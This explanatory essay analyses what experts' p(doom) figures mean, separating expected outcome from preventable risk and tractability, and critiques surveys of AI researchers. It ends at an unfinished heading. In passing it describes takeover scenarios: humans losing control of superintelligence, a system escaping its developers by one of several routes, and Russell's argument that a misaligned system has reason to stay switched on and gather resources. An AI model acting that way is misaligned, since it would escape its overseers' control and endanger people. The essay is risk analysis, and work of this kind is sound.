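# Expected Outcome and Perceived Tractability in Expert Views on AI Catastrophe

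## What experts are asked about AI catastrophe, and why one number is ambiguous

P(doom) is an informal name for the probability that a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a disaster of comparable size. AI researchers traded these numbers for years before many other people noticed. Interviewers now ask company heads for theirs, survey teams have asked thousands of researchers versions of the question, and forecasting organisations ask it with a specific date and death toll. The answers cover nearly the whole scale. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) listed Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, was at the other end. He calls any figure a wild guess and thinks AI doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

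The term reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was right. Alignment science is the study of how to make AI systems act according to human goals and values. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one.

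Readers of Hubinger's figure will probably want to know whether anyone can do anything about the danger, and the post offers little evidence either way. The lack of a plan might mean that the problem is close to hopeless, or that it is manageable and too few people have worked on it. The two men's conduct doesn't settle the question either. Coxon left, while Hubinger stayed and wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Their different decisions probably don't come from a disagreement over how dangerous the technology is.

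### What kind of probability this is

Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly one person expects something, on a scale from 0 (certain it won't happen) to 100% (certain it will). A person with a 10% degree of belief should expect the event about as strongly as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. A weather service can check its 10% forecasts by seeing whether, over many such days, rain falls on about one in ten, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way. Hubinger also wrote "greater than", so 10% is a lower bound, consistent with an estimate of 11% or 60%.

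Experts can legitimately state degrees of belief as probabilities, but listeners often misread them. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that most of the probabilities people meet, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, come from well-understood procedures, so people assume an AI researcher's figure does too. Valentine compares the researcher to a financial adviser who gives a portfolio a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed, which would anger the client even if the guess was sincere.

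Gold (2026) makes this complaint about Hubinger in particular in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID had populations to study and earlier outbreaks to compare, whereas nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction. Some people who give these figures agree. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk at 10–20%, but Scribner quotes him telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

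### Which event, by when, and on what assumption

"Doom" has no fixed meaning. Some people use it to mean human extinction. Others include the collapse of civilisation, or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose for good the ability to decide what happens to them. A person could put disempowerment at 40% and extinction at 5% without contradiction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has since joined its board, distinguished the two in a statement that Axios quoted. Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and said that "most people could die" if they lose control.

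The number can also refer to different time periods. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several possible meanings, including the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the probability that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the probability that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people in every area).

Coverage of Hubinger's post changed such details. His decade runs to 2036, but Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, reported his figure as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, opened with a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", a condition that is absent from the post Maxwell quotes further down. The added condition matters more than the wrong date because it makes the figure describe a world in which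 people neglect safety. The natural reading of the original post is that Hubinger was giving his overall expectation, which already accounts for whatever safeguards he thinks people will build.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also had an estimate reported as something more specific than he said. He gave Axios a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

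### Averages, surveys and forecasting exercises

Reports on groups of experts usually give a median or a mean. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, their sum divided by five, is 20%, a figure that nobody in the group believes, because the one very high answer pulls it up. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives a mean of about 14% among surveyed AI researchers, whose individual answers run from zero to near certainty. It compares them to a roomful of cardiologists who look at the same scans and disagree on whether the probability of heart failure is 0.1% or 99%. Such an average shows roughly how worried the group is, but it can't show what its members think anyone could do about the danger, because they weren't asked.

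A survey asks many people the same question, typically once, and reports how their answers spread. Respondents usually answer quickly, and nobody scores their answers afterwards. In a forecasting exercise, the organisers set a date and word the question so that a later observer could tell whether the event happened. They often choose participants for their past accuracy and collect their reasons as well as their numbers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock developed much of this approach, which Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, summarises as tying the forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford adds that waiting is not fully satisfactory when the prediction is that all humans will die.

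One way around this is to ask about smaller losses as well, since people can observe those and may learn from them about larger ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which several AI models make such forecasts every week, each with a short rationale, for events ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of the world's population. According to Harford, the models put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Everyone dying by 2036 would include a billion deaths by 2050, so the gap between these forecasts and Hubinger's figure is a real disagreement rather than a difference in wording.

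Most forecasting questions are unconditional. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of whether the Democrats will win an election. A conditional question would be how a Democratic win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks its models some conditional questions, such as how the risks change if AI capabilities advance faster or slower than expected. Conditional questions come closer to what Hubinger's readers wanted to know.

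### Four combinations of views

How likely a catastrophe is and how much people can influence it are separate questions. A person can think catastrophe is likely or unlikely and, in either case, that people can influence it a lot or a little. There are sensible reasons for each of these four views.

| | Easy to influence | Hard to influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | Companies are skipping checks that would catch most dangerous systems, and nobody looks ready to make them stop. | No one knows how to control a system much cleverer than people, and too many groups can build one for a ban to hold. |
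| **Unlikely** | Most of the danger comes from a few known faults, and engineers will probably fix them because the fixes are cheap. | Disaster would take a run of bad luck that nobody can foresee, so there is no obvious place to step in. |

A person can consistently call a catastrophe "likely but easy to influence", usually because they think a remedy exists but don't expect anyone to use it. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives a p(doom) of about 80%. The other 20% comes mostly from the chance that the US government stops everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, plus a bit from the possibility that the author is wrong about everything. Suppose, for illustration, that such a halt accounts for 15 of the 20 points and would remove the danger entirely. Catastrophe then follows in 80 of the 85 cases out of 100 without a halt, or about 94%. On these assumptions,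 someone who sounds nearly resigned thinks that one government policy would cut the risk from about 94% to almost nothing. The 80% doesn't show how hard it would be to get the government to adopt that policy.

Low numbers are just as hard to interpret. One researcher might say 2% because they think machines will never be capable of causing a catastrophe, and another because they are sure that governments and companies will take strong precautions as the danger gets closer. A listener who concludes from the second researcher's 2% that the precautions are unnecessary has misunderstood it, because the estimate depends on them.

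These differences matter for what people should do. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely but preventable has reason to push for the preventive step now, and to work on it or fund it. Someone who thinks it is unlikely and hard to influence has reason to work on other problems and perhaps watch for new ways to reduce the risk. Here the person with the higher p(doom) also has more reason to act. But p(doom) gives the wrong ranking when one person thinks catastrophe is likely but hard to prevent and another thinks it is unlikely but preventable. If Ana thinks a large safety programme would lower the risk from 60% to 59.9%, and Ben thinks it would lower the risk from 3% to 1%, Ben expects twenty times the reduction Ana does, even though his p(doom) is a twentieth of hers.

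Someone who gives a 10% probability of catastrophe could think further effort would remove anywhere from zero to 10 percentage points of that risk, but no more.

The comparison with aircraft, which many people made in September, hides this gap. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. That number would be enough for a passenger to act on, because everyone knows the remedy is to stay off the plane or ground the fleet. With AI, people disagree about what the equivalent of grounding would be, whether anyone could arrange it and how much it would help.

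### The quarrel over p(doom)

Much of the criticism concerns reliability. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". The academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using such estimates in government in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Gold wants researchers to warn the public without giving numbers.

Harford's criticism, from October 2026, goes further because it would apply even if someone found a reliable method. Harford argues that people make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to help with a decision. Even an accurate prediction may not help. Harford borrows the example of a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. Their forecast may have been exactly right, but they had not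 thought seriously about whether that power would be in mainframes, which they sold, or in laptops and game consoles, which they didn't. Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about regulating AI or stopping it from killing everyone. The mainframe example fits the problem of tractability (how much extra effort would lower the risk), because even a perfectly calibrated p(doom) could be the wrong quantity for someone deciding what to do.

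*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that "I'm worried about AI" could mean almost anything, whereas even a rough number, honestly given, shows how seriously the speaker takes the threat and lets others ask why. When an employee of an AI company gives a number below 1%, the paper takes this to suggest that the person hasn't met the arguments. With an employee who says 80%, the conversation can move straight to what people in that position should be doing. A rough number does seem enough to show the size of a concern, since 1% and 80% are far apart even if both are very imprecise. The move from "80%" to "what should you be doing" is weaker, because it assumes that something would help, and a person may have reached 80% because they believe nothing will.

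Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose own figure Shendruk lists as above 95%, dislikes the practice too. "You want action-conditional doom", he wrote in a thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, meaning a probability for each thing people might do. He also warned that people with the same number may have wildly different models of how things work, and proposed asking instead for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. The same post suggests a simpler fix, which is to ask separately for the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and for the chance all things considered. One commenter objected that the people who eventually build superintelligence will use different techniques, so the first figure could greatly overstate the danger, and others would then quote it as an unconditional prediction. The worry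 that the condition will be dropped seems fair, given how quickly a condition that Hubinger never stated appeared in a news report.

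## Expected outcome, preventable risk and the effect of extra effort, defined

Suppose that a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and that people either make one particular response to the danger or don't. The response could be a treaty, a testing law or a large research programme. An expert who wants to work out an overall probability then needs three judgments. Default risk, r0, is the probability of catastrophe if nobody makes the response. Risk under the response, r1, is the probability if people do make it. The response probability, q, is how likely the expert thinks people are to make it. The expected outcome is the average of the two risks, with each counting in proportion to how likely that future is:

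expected outcome = (1 − q) · r0 + q · r1

Preventable risk is r0 − r1, the number of percentage points that the response would remove. The same formula can be written as

expected outcome = r0 − q · (r0 − r1)

An expert starts from the default risk and takes off the preventable risk multiplied by the chance that people make the response. It follows that if q rises by ten points, the expected outcome falls by a tenth of the preventable risk. (This treats r0 and r1 as what would happen if people did or didn't respond, which can differ from the risk in the futures where they happen to.)

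Three experts could all answer 20% for different reasons. Expert A thinks AI is very dangerous but that a good remedy exists and people will probably use it. A puts the default risk at 50%, the risk under the response at 5% and q at two thirds, so the expected risk is (1/3 × 50%) + (2/3 × 5%) = 20%. Expert B thinks the response would barely matter, and C thinks it would work very well but that nobody will carry it out. The table also includes D, who thinks catastrophe is likely but preventable, and E, who thinks it is unlikely but hard to influence.

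| Expert | r0 | r1 | q | Expected outcome | Preventable risk | Fall if q rises by ten points | Fall if the response becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 2/3 | 20% | 45 points | 4.5 points | 15 points |
| B | 21% | 19% | 1/2 | 20% | 2 points | 0.2 points | 1 point |
| C | 20% | 2% | 0 | 20% | 18 points | 1.8 points | 18 points |
| D | 90% | 10% | 1/4 | 70% | 80 points | 8 points | 60 points |
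| E | 3.1% | 2.9% | 1/2 | 3% | 0.2 points | 0.02 points | 0.1 points |

A, B and C would appear to agree in a survey that asked only for p(doom), but A expects a ten-point rise in q to have more than twenty times the effect that B expects.

A small extra effort does more good if A is right, because A's preventable risk is larger. But guaranteeing the response would do more good if C is right. A already puts the chance of a response at two in three, so A's 20% includes a reduction of 30 of the 45 preventable points, and only 15 are left to gain.

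These figures don't yet measure tractability, because they leave out the cost of raising q. If raising q by ten points costs $100 million in A's world and $10 million in C's, a million dollars reduces risk by 0.045 points in A's and 0.18 in C's, four times as much. Effort can also make the response more effective instead of more likely. Research that cut r1 by two points would lower A's expected outcome by about 1.3 points, but it wouldn't change C's, because C doesn't expect anyone to use the results.

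### Similar measures in medicine and decision analysis

Epidemiologists face a similar problem, because the amount of disease in a population depends on how many people already take some protection against it. Gonçalves and Suzuki (2026), in *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions*, define the preventable fraction as the share of observed cases that would disappear if everyone had the treatment. In their invented trial, half of the highest-risk patients get a preventive treatment. 
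Among these patients, 50% of the untreated and 30% of the treated fall ill, or 40% overall. Treating everyone would lower that to 30%, so the preventable fraction is a quarter.

This is the formula above with r0 at 50%, r1 at 30% and q at one half, except that q is now a share of patients rather than a degree of belief. The corresponding figure for an AI expert is the expected outcome minus r1, divided by the expected outcome, which is 75% for A, 5% for B and 90% for C. The big difference is that doctors can count illnesses among treated and untreated patients, whereas an AI expert has to imagine at least one of the two futures.

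A companion measure, the prevented fraction, is the share of harm that existing protection has averted. *Use of the prevented fraction for the population to determine deaths averted* applies it to physical activity and traces it to Miettinen in 1974. For AI experts it would be (r0 − expected outcome) / r0, which is 60% for A and zero for C. C isn't counting on any efforts to lower the risk, but A is, so A's 20% is a reason to keep those efforts up.

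Both measures differ from the attributable fraction, the share of disease that would disappear if people removed its cause. *HIV Due to Female Sex Work* describes this as the maximum reduction achievable in theory, and cautions that it isn't exactly the share that people can prevent in practice. Without AI there would be no AI catastrophe, so the attributable fraction is always 100% and is useless here. A preventable fraction is more useful because it requires someone to specify a response.

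Gonçalves and Suzuki also prove a result about treatments that work better in some groups than in others. The overall preventable fraction is an average across the groups, weighted by each group's share of the cases rather than its share of the population. The same arithmetic applies to an expert who is unsure what kind of problem AI is. Suppose the expert thinks controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the risk is 38% and the response does nothing. If it is easy, the risk is 2% and the response removes all of it. The overall risk is then 20%, and the response removes only one percentage point, or a twentieth of it, because it works only where the risk was already low. An expert can therefore give a response a 50% chance of working perfectly and still expect it to remove little risk, so "there's a decent chance this would work" is weak evidence that it would remove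 much.

Decision analysts, who help people choose under uncertainty, estimate what influence over an outcome is worth. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman (2016) describe the value of control as the most a person should pay a hypothetical wizard to control an uncertain variable as well as possible. The value of clairvoyance, by contrast, is the most the person should pay just to observe the variable before deciding. If all that matters is avoiding the catastrophe, a wizard who could prevent it outright would be worth 20 points of risk to each of A, B and C. A wizard who could only guarantee the response would be worth 15 points to A, 1 to B and 18 to C. Real governments and funders are much more like the weaker wizard, but p(doom) measures the value of the stronger one.

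Shachter and Heckerman call a variable unresponsive to a set of decisions if no choice among those decisions would change it. Their example is a patient's genotype, which is unresponsive to the choice of drug but becomes responsive once gene therapy is an option. Similarly, how hard AI risk is to influence depends on whose decisions are considered. It may be very responsive to what a government can do even if nothing a university can do would change it.

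### What "tractable" can mean

People use "tractable" in at least four senses. A risk may be technically solvable, meaning some known or discoverable method would make r1 low. Reducing it may be politically achievable, meaning the people who would have to adopt the method could plausibly come to do so, which is a claim about q. The risk may respond to marginal effort, so that one more dollar or researcher lowers the expected outcome by a worthwhile amount. Or a particular person may be able to influence it. Any of these can be true while another is false.

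Limiting computer chips is a good example of a problem with a technical solution but not a political one. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that the chips used to train large models are scarce and extremely hard to make, and that researchers have promising proposals for monitoring them. If governments agreed on a limit, they might well be able to enforce it. But AI developers are in a race. Each stands to gain a lot by winning, would bear only part of the harm it risks causing, and can't make its rivals stop by stopping itself.

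A problem can also be technically solvable while the next bit of effort achieves nothing. Suppose a system could escape its developers by any of ten routes, all of which engineers know how to close. Closing the ninth doesn't help if the system will use the tenth. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (Matheson and Matheson, 2005) develops models of imperfect control partly because analysts can give bad advice when perfect control is worth a lot and slightly worse control is worth little. Cappelen and colleagues think long-term oversight of AI is somewhat like this, because small risks accumulate over thousands of years and the safeguards would have to be nearly perfect.

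The political and marginal senses differ when a legislature is already certain to pass a testing law, because the law is achievable but another donation to the campaign for it adds nothing. Conversely, a treaty may be unlikely, but so few people may be working on it that a modest grant doubles its chances from 1% to 2%.

What one person can do is yet another question. A company may know how to fix a fault in its model, while an outside researcher without access to the model can't fix it. A chief executive might be able to call off a risky launch that no government is willing to forbid. And an extra million dollars might greatly speed up a safety project, but a student with neither the money nor the training might still have no way to help.

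One commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* proposed sorting outcomes into a few broad levels of likelihood and separately asking "how much, if any, will my actions change things". The second question is better than p(doom) for a person choosing what to do, but the answer will nearly always look tiny. If a law would cut the risk by ten percentage points and one campaigner raises its chance of passing by one in ten thousand, the campaigner has reduced the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. A person could report that figure and still believe, without contradiction, that humanity could remove most of the danger.

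Someone deciding where to put money or staff needs to know how much difference extra effort would make, so the unqualified term "tractability" is best kept for that. The technical and political senses of the term give reasons to expect a large or small effect, but they can mislead when used in place of the effect itself.

### Surviving because people act

Cappelen and colleagues, who are philosophers, offer a way to tell a low p(doom) that relies on people's precautions from one that assumes the danger will never arise. They ask how humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years, where failing to survive includes near-extinction and the loss of any ability to make meaningful choices. They describe four "survival stories":

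- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

The paper treats these as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough. A person calculates p(doom) by estimating the chance that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones failed, and multiplying the four numbers. The paper's "alignment fan" gives the layers success rates of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order above, so the chance of destruction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. A pessimist who gives every layer 10% gets about 66%, and a strong optimist who gives every layer 90% gets 0.01%.

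According to Cappelen and colleagues, a technical plateau "requires very little of us", whereas a ban or a working system of oversight exists only if people create it. Alignment seems to fall in between. Researchers might achieve it through hard work, or powerful systems might turn out to have harmless goals, such as pursuing obscure mathematics. So a person who expects humanity to survive through alignment hasn't yet said whether anyone needs to act.

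Two forecasters can both put p(doom) at 10% for different reasons. One thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will reach a technical plateau, and that nothing will save humanity without one. The other is sure that AI will become extremely powerful but thinks there is a 90% chance that a ban, alignment research or oversight will work. If everyone gave up on safety, the first forecaster's estimate would stay at 10% and the second's would rise to nearly 100%.

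The layers can also show roughly how much an improvement would lower p(doom). If better monitoring raised the success rate of oversight from 40% to 50%, the alignment fan's p(doom) would fall from 21.6% to 18%. Raising it from 10% to 20% would lower the pessimist's p(doom) by 7.3 points, a larger drop because the pessimist thinks the world is much more likely to depend on that last layer. But the pessimist may also think that ten points of reliability are much harder to gain, so the larger drop doesn't by itself make oversight more tractable on the pessimist's view.

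Cappelen and colleagues, like Yudkowsky, suggest in a footnote that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more useful for decisions than the unconditional probability. This conditional probability has to include the strategy's side effects. Shachter and Heckerman give the example of a software upgrade that fixes old bugs and introduces new ones. In an example from *AI Survival Stories*, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody is alarmed enough to halt AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The safety technology raised the risk in this example, so the preventable risk is negative.

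The scenario works only if losing a city would have led to a lasting ban. The paper gives reasons for doubt, noting that air pollution kills roughly seven million people a year but has not led to a systematic ban on the devices that cause it. Still, the scenario shows that a countermeasure can achieve its immediate aim and leave people worse off, so an expert who gives r1 should consider the whole future that follows the response.

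### What counts as no further effort

The weak point in these definitions is r0, the risk if people make no protective effort beyond some baseline, because it isn't obvious what that world looks like. AI companies already test their models and train them to refuse dangerous requests, partly because customers want products that behave well. If "no effort" means that they stop, the expert has to imagine companies getting worse at making their own products. If it means only that nobody adds anything new, the expert has to imagine governments failing to respond to repeated accidents.

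Katja Grace, an AI researcher who writes the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, observes that people who talk about p(doom) usually mean the probability of doom on the current trajectory, and that it is unclear whether this trajectory includes our own actions. If it does, they are giving an expected outcome, and if it doesn't, something closer to default risk. One of Grace's readers replied that his figure depends heavily on how he expects the leaders of AI companies to behave, including how they change course as new evidence comes in. He thought that unusually thoughtful policies might halve the risk. His reply shows how much risk he thinks better policy could still remove, but not how much risk he thinks there would be if nobody changed course.

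Risk managers have argued about this for years under the names inherent risk and residual risk. Inherent risk is what an organisation faces before it does anything about a danger, and residual risk is what remains after its controls. The State of Tennessee's *Inherent and Residual Risk* compares them to water above and below a filter. Security Art Work's *De-constructing risk management (I)* (2021) points out that the distinction makes perfect sense in theory, but that ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, doesn't define inherent risk.

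Inherent risk, meaning the risk with no controls in place, is hard to estimate. Slabotsky's *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds* describes clients whose estimates of "inherent" risk left out only some of their controls. To leave out all of them, they would have had to imagine a firm that hires people without interviews and has no locks on its doors, and almost any risk looks high for such a firm. Jack Jones, who created a widely used model for measuring information risk, later suggested a way to put a number on the no-controls case. For ransomware, he sets the chance of an attack within a year at 100% and the loss at the full value of the business. This method would give much the same answer for every company, so it can't help anyone choose between precautions.

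Jones's other, more useful suggestion is to start from the current level of risk, with existing controls in place, and ask how much would remain after additional ones. People can choose the baseline explicitly, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* when they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. In their business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures aimed specifically at AI risk. Even an expert who is sure that this won't happen can picture it.

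It still isn't always clear whether something counts as an existing practice or a new measure. For example, a company may already have promised to tighten its security once its models reach a certain level, and keeping that promise could count as either. Giving the baseline a date and a list of included safeguards would settle most such cases. Two experts who use different baselines will report different preventable risks even if they agree about everything else, so their figures are comparable only if both say what they included.

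With a fixed baseline, the two-way formula also may not cover everything that an expert thinks could happen, because people might neither stand still nor make the full response. The formula then needs another term for each further possibility. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that practice stays frozen, with a 50% risk of catastrophe; a 50% chance of the full response, with a 5% risk; and a 30% chance of half-measures, with a 25% risk. The expected outcome is again 20% (10 + 2.5 + 7.5), and the full response still removes 45 points compared with the baseline. But the benefit of making that response ten points more likely now depends on what it replaces. The risk falls by 4.5 points if it replaces standing still, but by only 2 if it replaces half-measures.

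## What surveys of AI researchers leave unstated

Most of what people know about AI researchers' views on catastrophe comes from one series of surveys. Katja Grace has led it since 2016 for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveying people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The 2016 survey drew 352 responses. The 2022 and 2023 surveys, both reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), drew 738 and 2,778. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) still described those results as "coming soon".

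The figures people usually quote are from October 2023, which makes them old by the standards of the field. At the time, respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The figures are more useful as a record of how researchers answered a particular kind of question than as a guide to what they believe today.

### The extinction questions

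The 2016 survey had one question that mentioned extinction. It asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Later surveys kept this question and added others about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

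| What respondents gave a probability for | Median, 2016 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean and sample, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 5% | 5% | |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | | 5% | 5% | 16.2% (n = 1,321) |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or disempowerment | | 10% | 10% | 19.4% (n = 661) |
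| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | | | 5% | 14.4% (n = 655) |

Each respondent in 2023 got the first question and one of the other three, chosen at random. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

The third row is odd because the median for losing control of AI was 10%, twice the median for a catastrophe from AI advances of any kind. Losing control is only one way such a catastrophe could happen, so nobody should think it more likely. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the gap probably comes from the few words that differed rather than from differences between the groups. Perhaps naming a specific failure made it easier to imagine.

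None of the four questions specifies what respondents should assume about how people will react to the danger. A researcher has to decide whether to assume that governments regulate AI, companies solve the safety problems in time, or everyone carries on as in 2023. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 12% if practice stays as it is and 2% with a serious international effort, and that the effort has a 70% chance of happening. The expected outcome is then 5%, but the researcher could reasonably take the question to be about the present course and answer 12%. Two colleagues with the same beliefs could therefore appear to disagree by more than a factor of two.

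In the same survey's questions about building AI, Grace and colleagues separated what people could do from what they will do, but they didn't do this in the questions about surviving it. They defined a task as feasible for AI if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it within a year if it chose to, and they told respondents to "ignore the question of whether they would choose to". Their questions about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive also explicitly assumed that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". A matching question about survival would have asked how far the best-placed governments and companies could reduce the risk if they chose to.

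The question in the first row of the table assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Of the survival stories that Cappelen and colleagues describe, this rules out a permanent technical plateau and a permanent ban. It leaves alignment and oversight open, so the answers don't give default risk either. Someone who is sure that governments will permanently ban the technology should give a lower answer to the unconditional question than to this one. Everyone who finished the 2023 survey answered both kinds of question, so their individual answers might contain some information about this, though "extremely bad" can cover outcomes that "extinction or disempowerment" doesn't.

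Unstated assumptions can greatly affect AI researchers' forecasts. Respondents' forecast for full automation of all occupations was 2116, nearly 70 years after their forecast for high-level machine intelligence, although the two definitions describe almost the same thing. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They mention, among other possibilities, that only the machine intelligence questions came with the instruction about disruption, and that respondents thought through particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before forecasting full automation.

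Before sending out their survey, Grace and colleagues had test respondents take it while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant. The same procedure could show how many people answer an extinction question by imagining the present course continuing, and how many by imagining the course they consider most likely.

### Importance, difficulty and value

The surveys also include questions about whether work on the problem is worthwhile. These start from an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell worries that designers will give a highly capable system a goal that doesn't quite match human values. Almost any goal gives the system a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, and the system may push anything its goal leaves out to an extreme. Respondents said whether this is an important problem and, compared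 with other problems in AI, how valuable it is to work on today and how hard it is.

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% called it harder or much harder than other AI problems. But they did not generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems.

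This is the best evidence in the series that researchers separate the size of a problem from the benefit of working on it. A researcher can consistently think that the problem matters and is hard, and that nobody could make much progress on it in 2023 because the dangerous systems didn't exist yet.

The value question still falls well short of measuring tractability, because respondents are comparing alignment with other problems in AI. Suppose one researcher thinks a decade of alignment work would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, and another thinks it would cut it only to 9.9%. Both could answer "as valuable as other problems" if the first also expects AI research to cure several diseases and the second thinks most AI research is pointless. Difficulty is also not the opposite of tractability, since a hard problem may be neglected.

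Respondents also said how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. About 70% answered "more" or "much more" in 2023, up from about half in 2016. Grace and colleagues defined this research broadly, as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, so someone who worries about unreliable medical software but never thinks about extinction could answer "much more". A person could also think the research is unlikely to succeed but cheap enough to be worth expanding.

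Grace breaks down the extinction answers by factors including where people studied, whether they work in industry, and how much they had thought about the subject, but not by how they rated the value of alignment work, which is the comparison that matters most here. If people who put the risk at 30% rate that work no higher than people who put it at 1%, then high estimates probably include a good deal of pessimism about what anyone can do. The comparison looks feasible, since everyone who finished the survey got an extinction question, and AI Impacts released open-source code with a reanalysis of the 2023 survey in December 2024. But it would only correlate a probability with a five-point scale, so it couldn't show how many percentage points of risk respondents think are preventable.

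### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported his reasons. He thought many of the questions reflected the point of view of people already convinced of an existential threat. Some asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also felt that the survey focused on how much to worry, when it should have focused on analysing the risks carefully and setting policy to reduce them.

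The complaint about the assumption seems only half right. It is reasonable to ask what would happen if a technology existed, as long as people who quote the answer keep the "if". The three questions that mention disempowerment don't include the assumption, yet they gave similar medians. His point about policy is stronger. A survey designed around it would have asked what various measures could achieve.

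Grace's *FAQ* replies to critics in general, without naming Dietterich. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so few unconcerned researchers can have quit after seeing what the survey asked. Respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median answer of 5%, the same as everyone else's.

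Grace concedes that some people refuse to take part because of their opinions, as Dietterich did. A tiny informal poll suggested to Grace that they might make up 10% of non-respondents. About 85% of the people invited didn't take part, so a tenth of them would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of those would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who did answer, the true median would fall at about the 45th percentile of the answers collected. By Grace's account, the 45th percentile of the extinction answers is still 5%. Refusals like Dietterich's therefore don't explain the result unless they are much more common than the poll suggested.

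These are good replies to the charge that the wrong people answered, but they have no bearing on what the people who answered "5%" were assuming about everyone else's behaviour. Grace argues that the surveys refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and recommends responding to them with more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers. Ambiguity about respondents' assumptions does little harm for that purpose, but it matters a lot to someone deciding which policy to support.

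### Adding "largely unimpeded"

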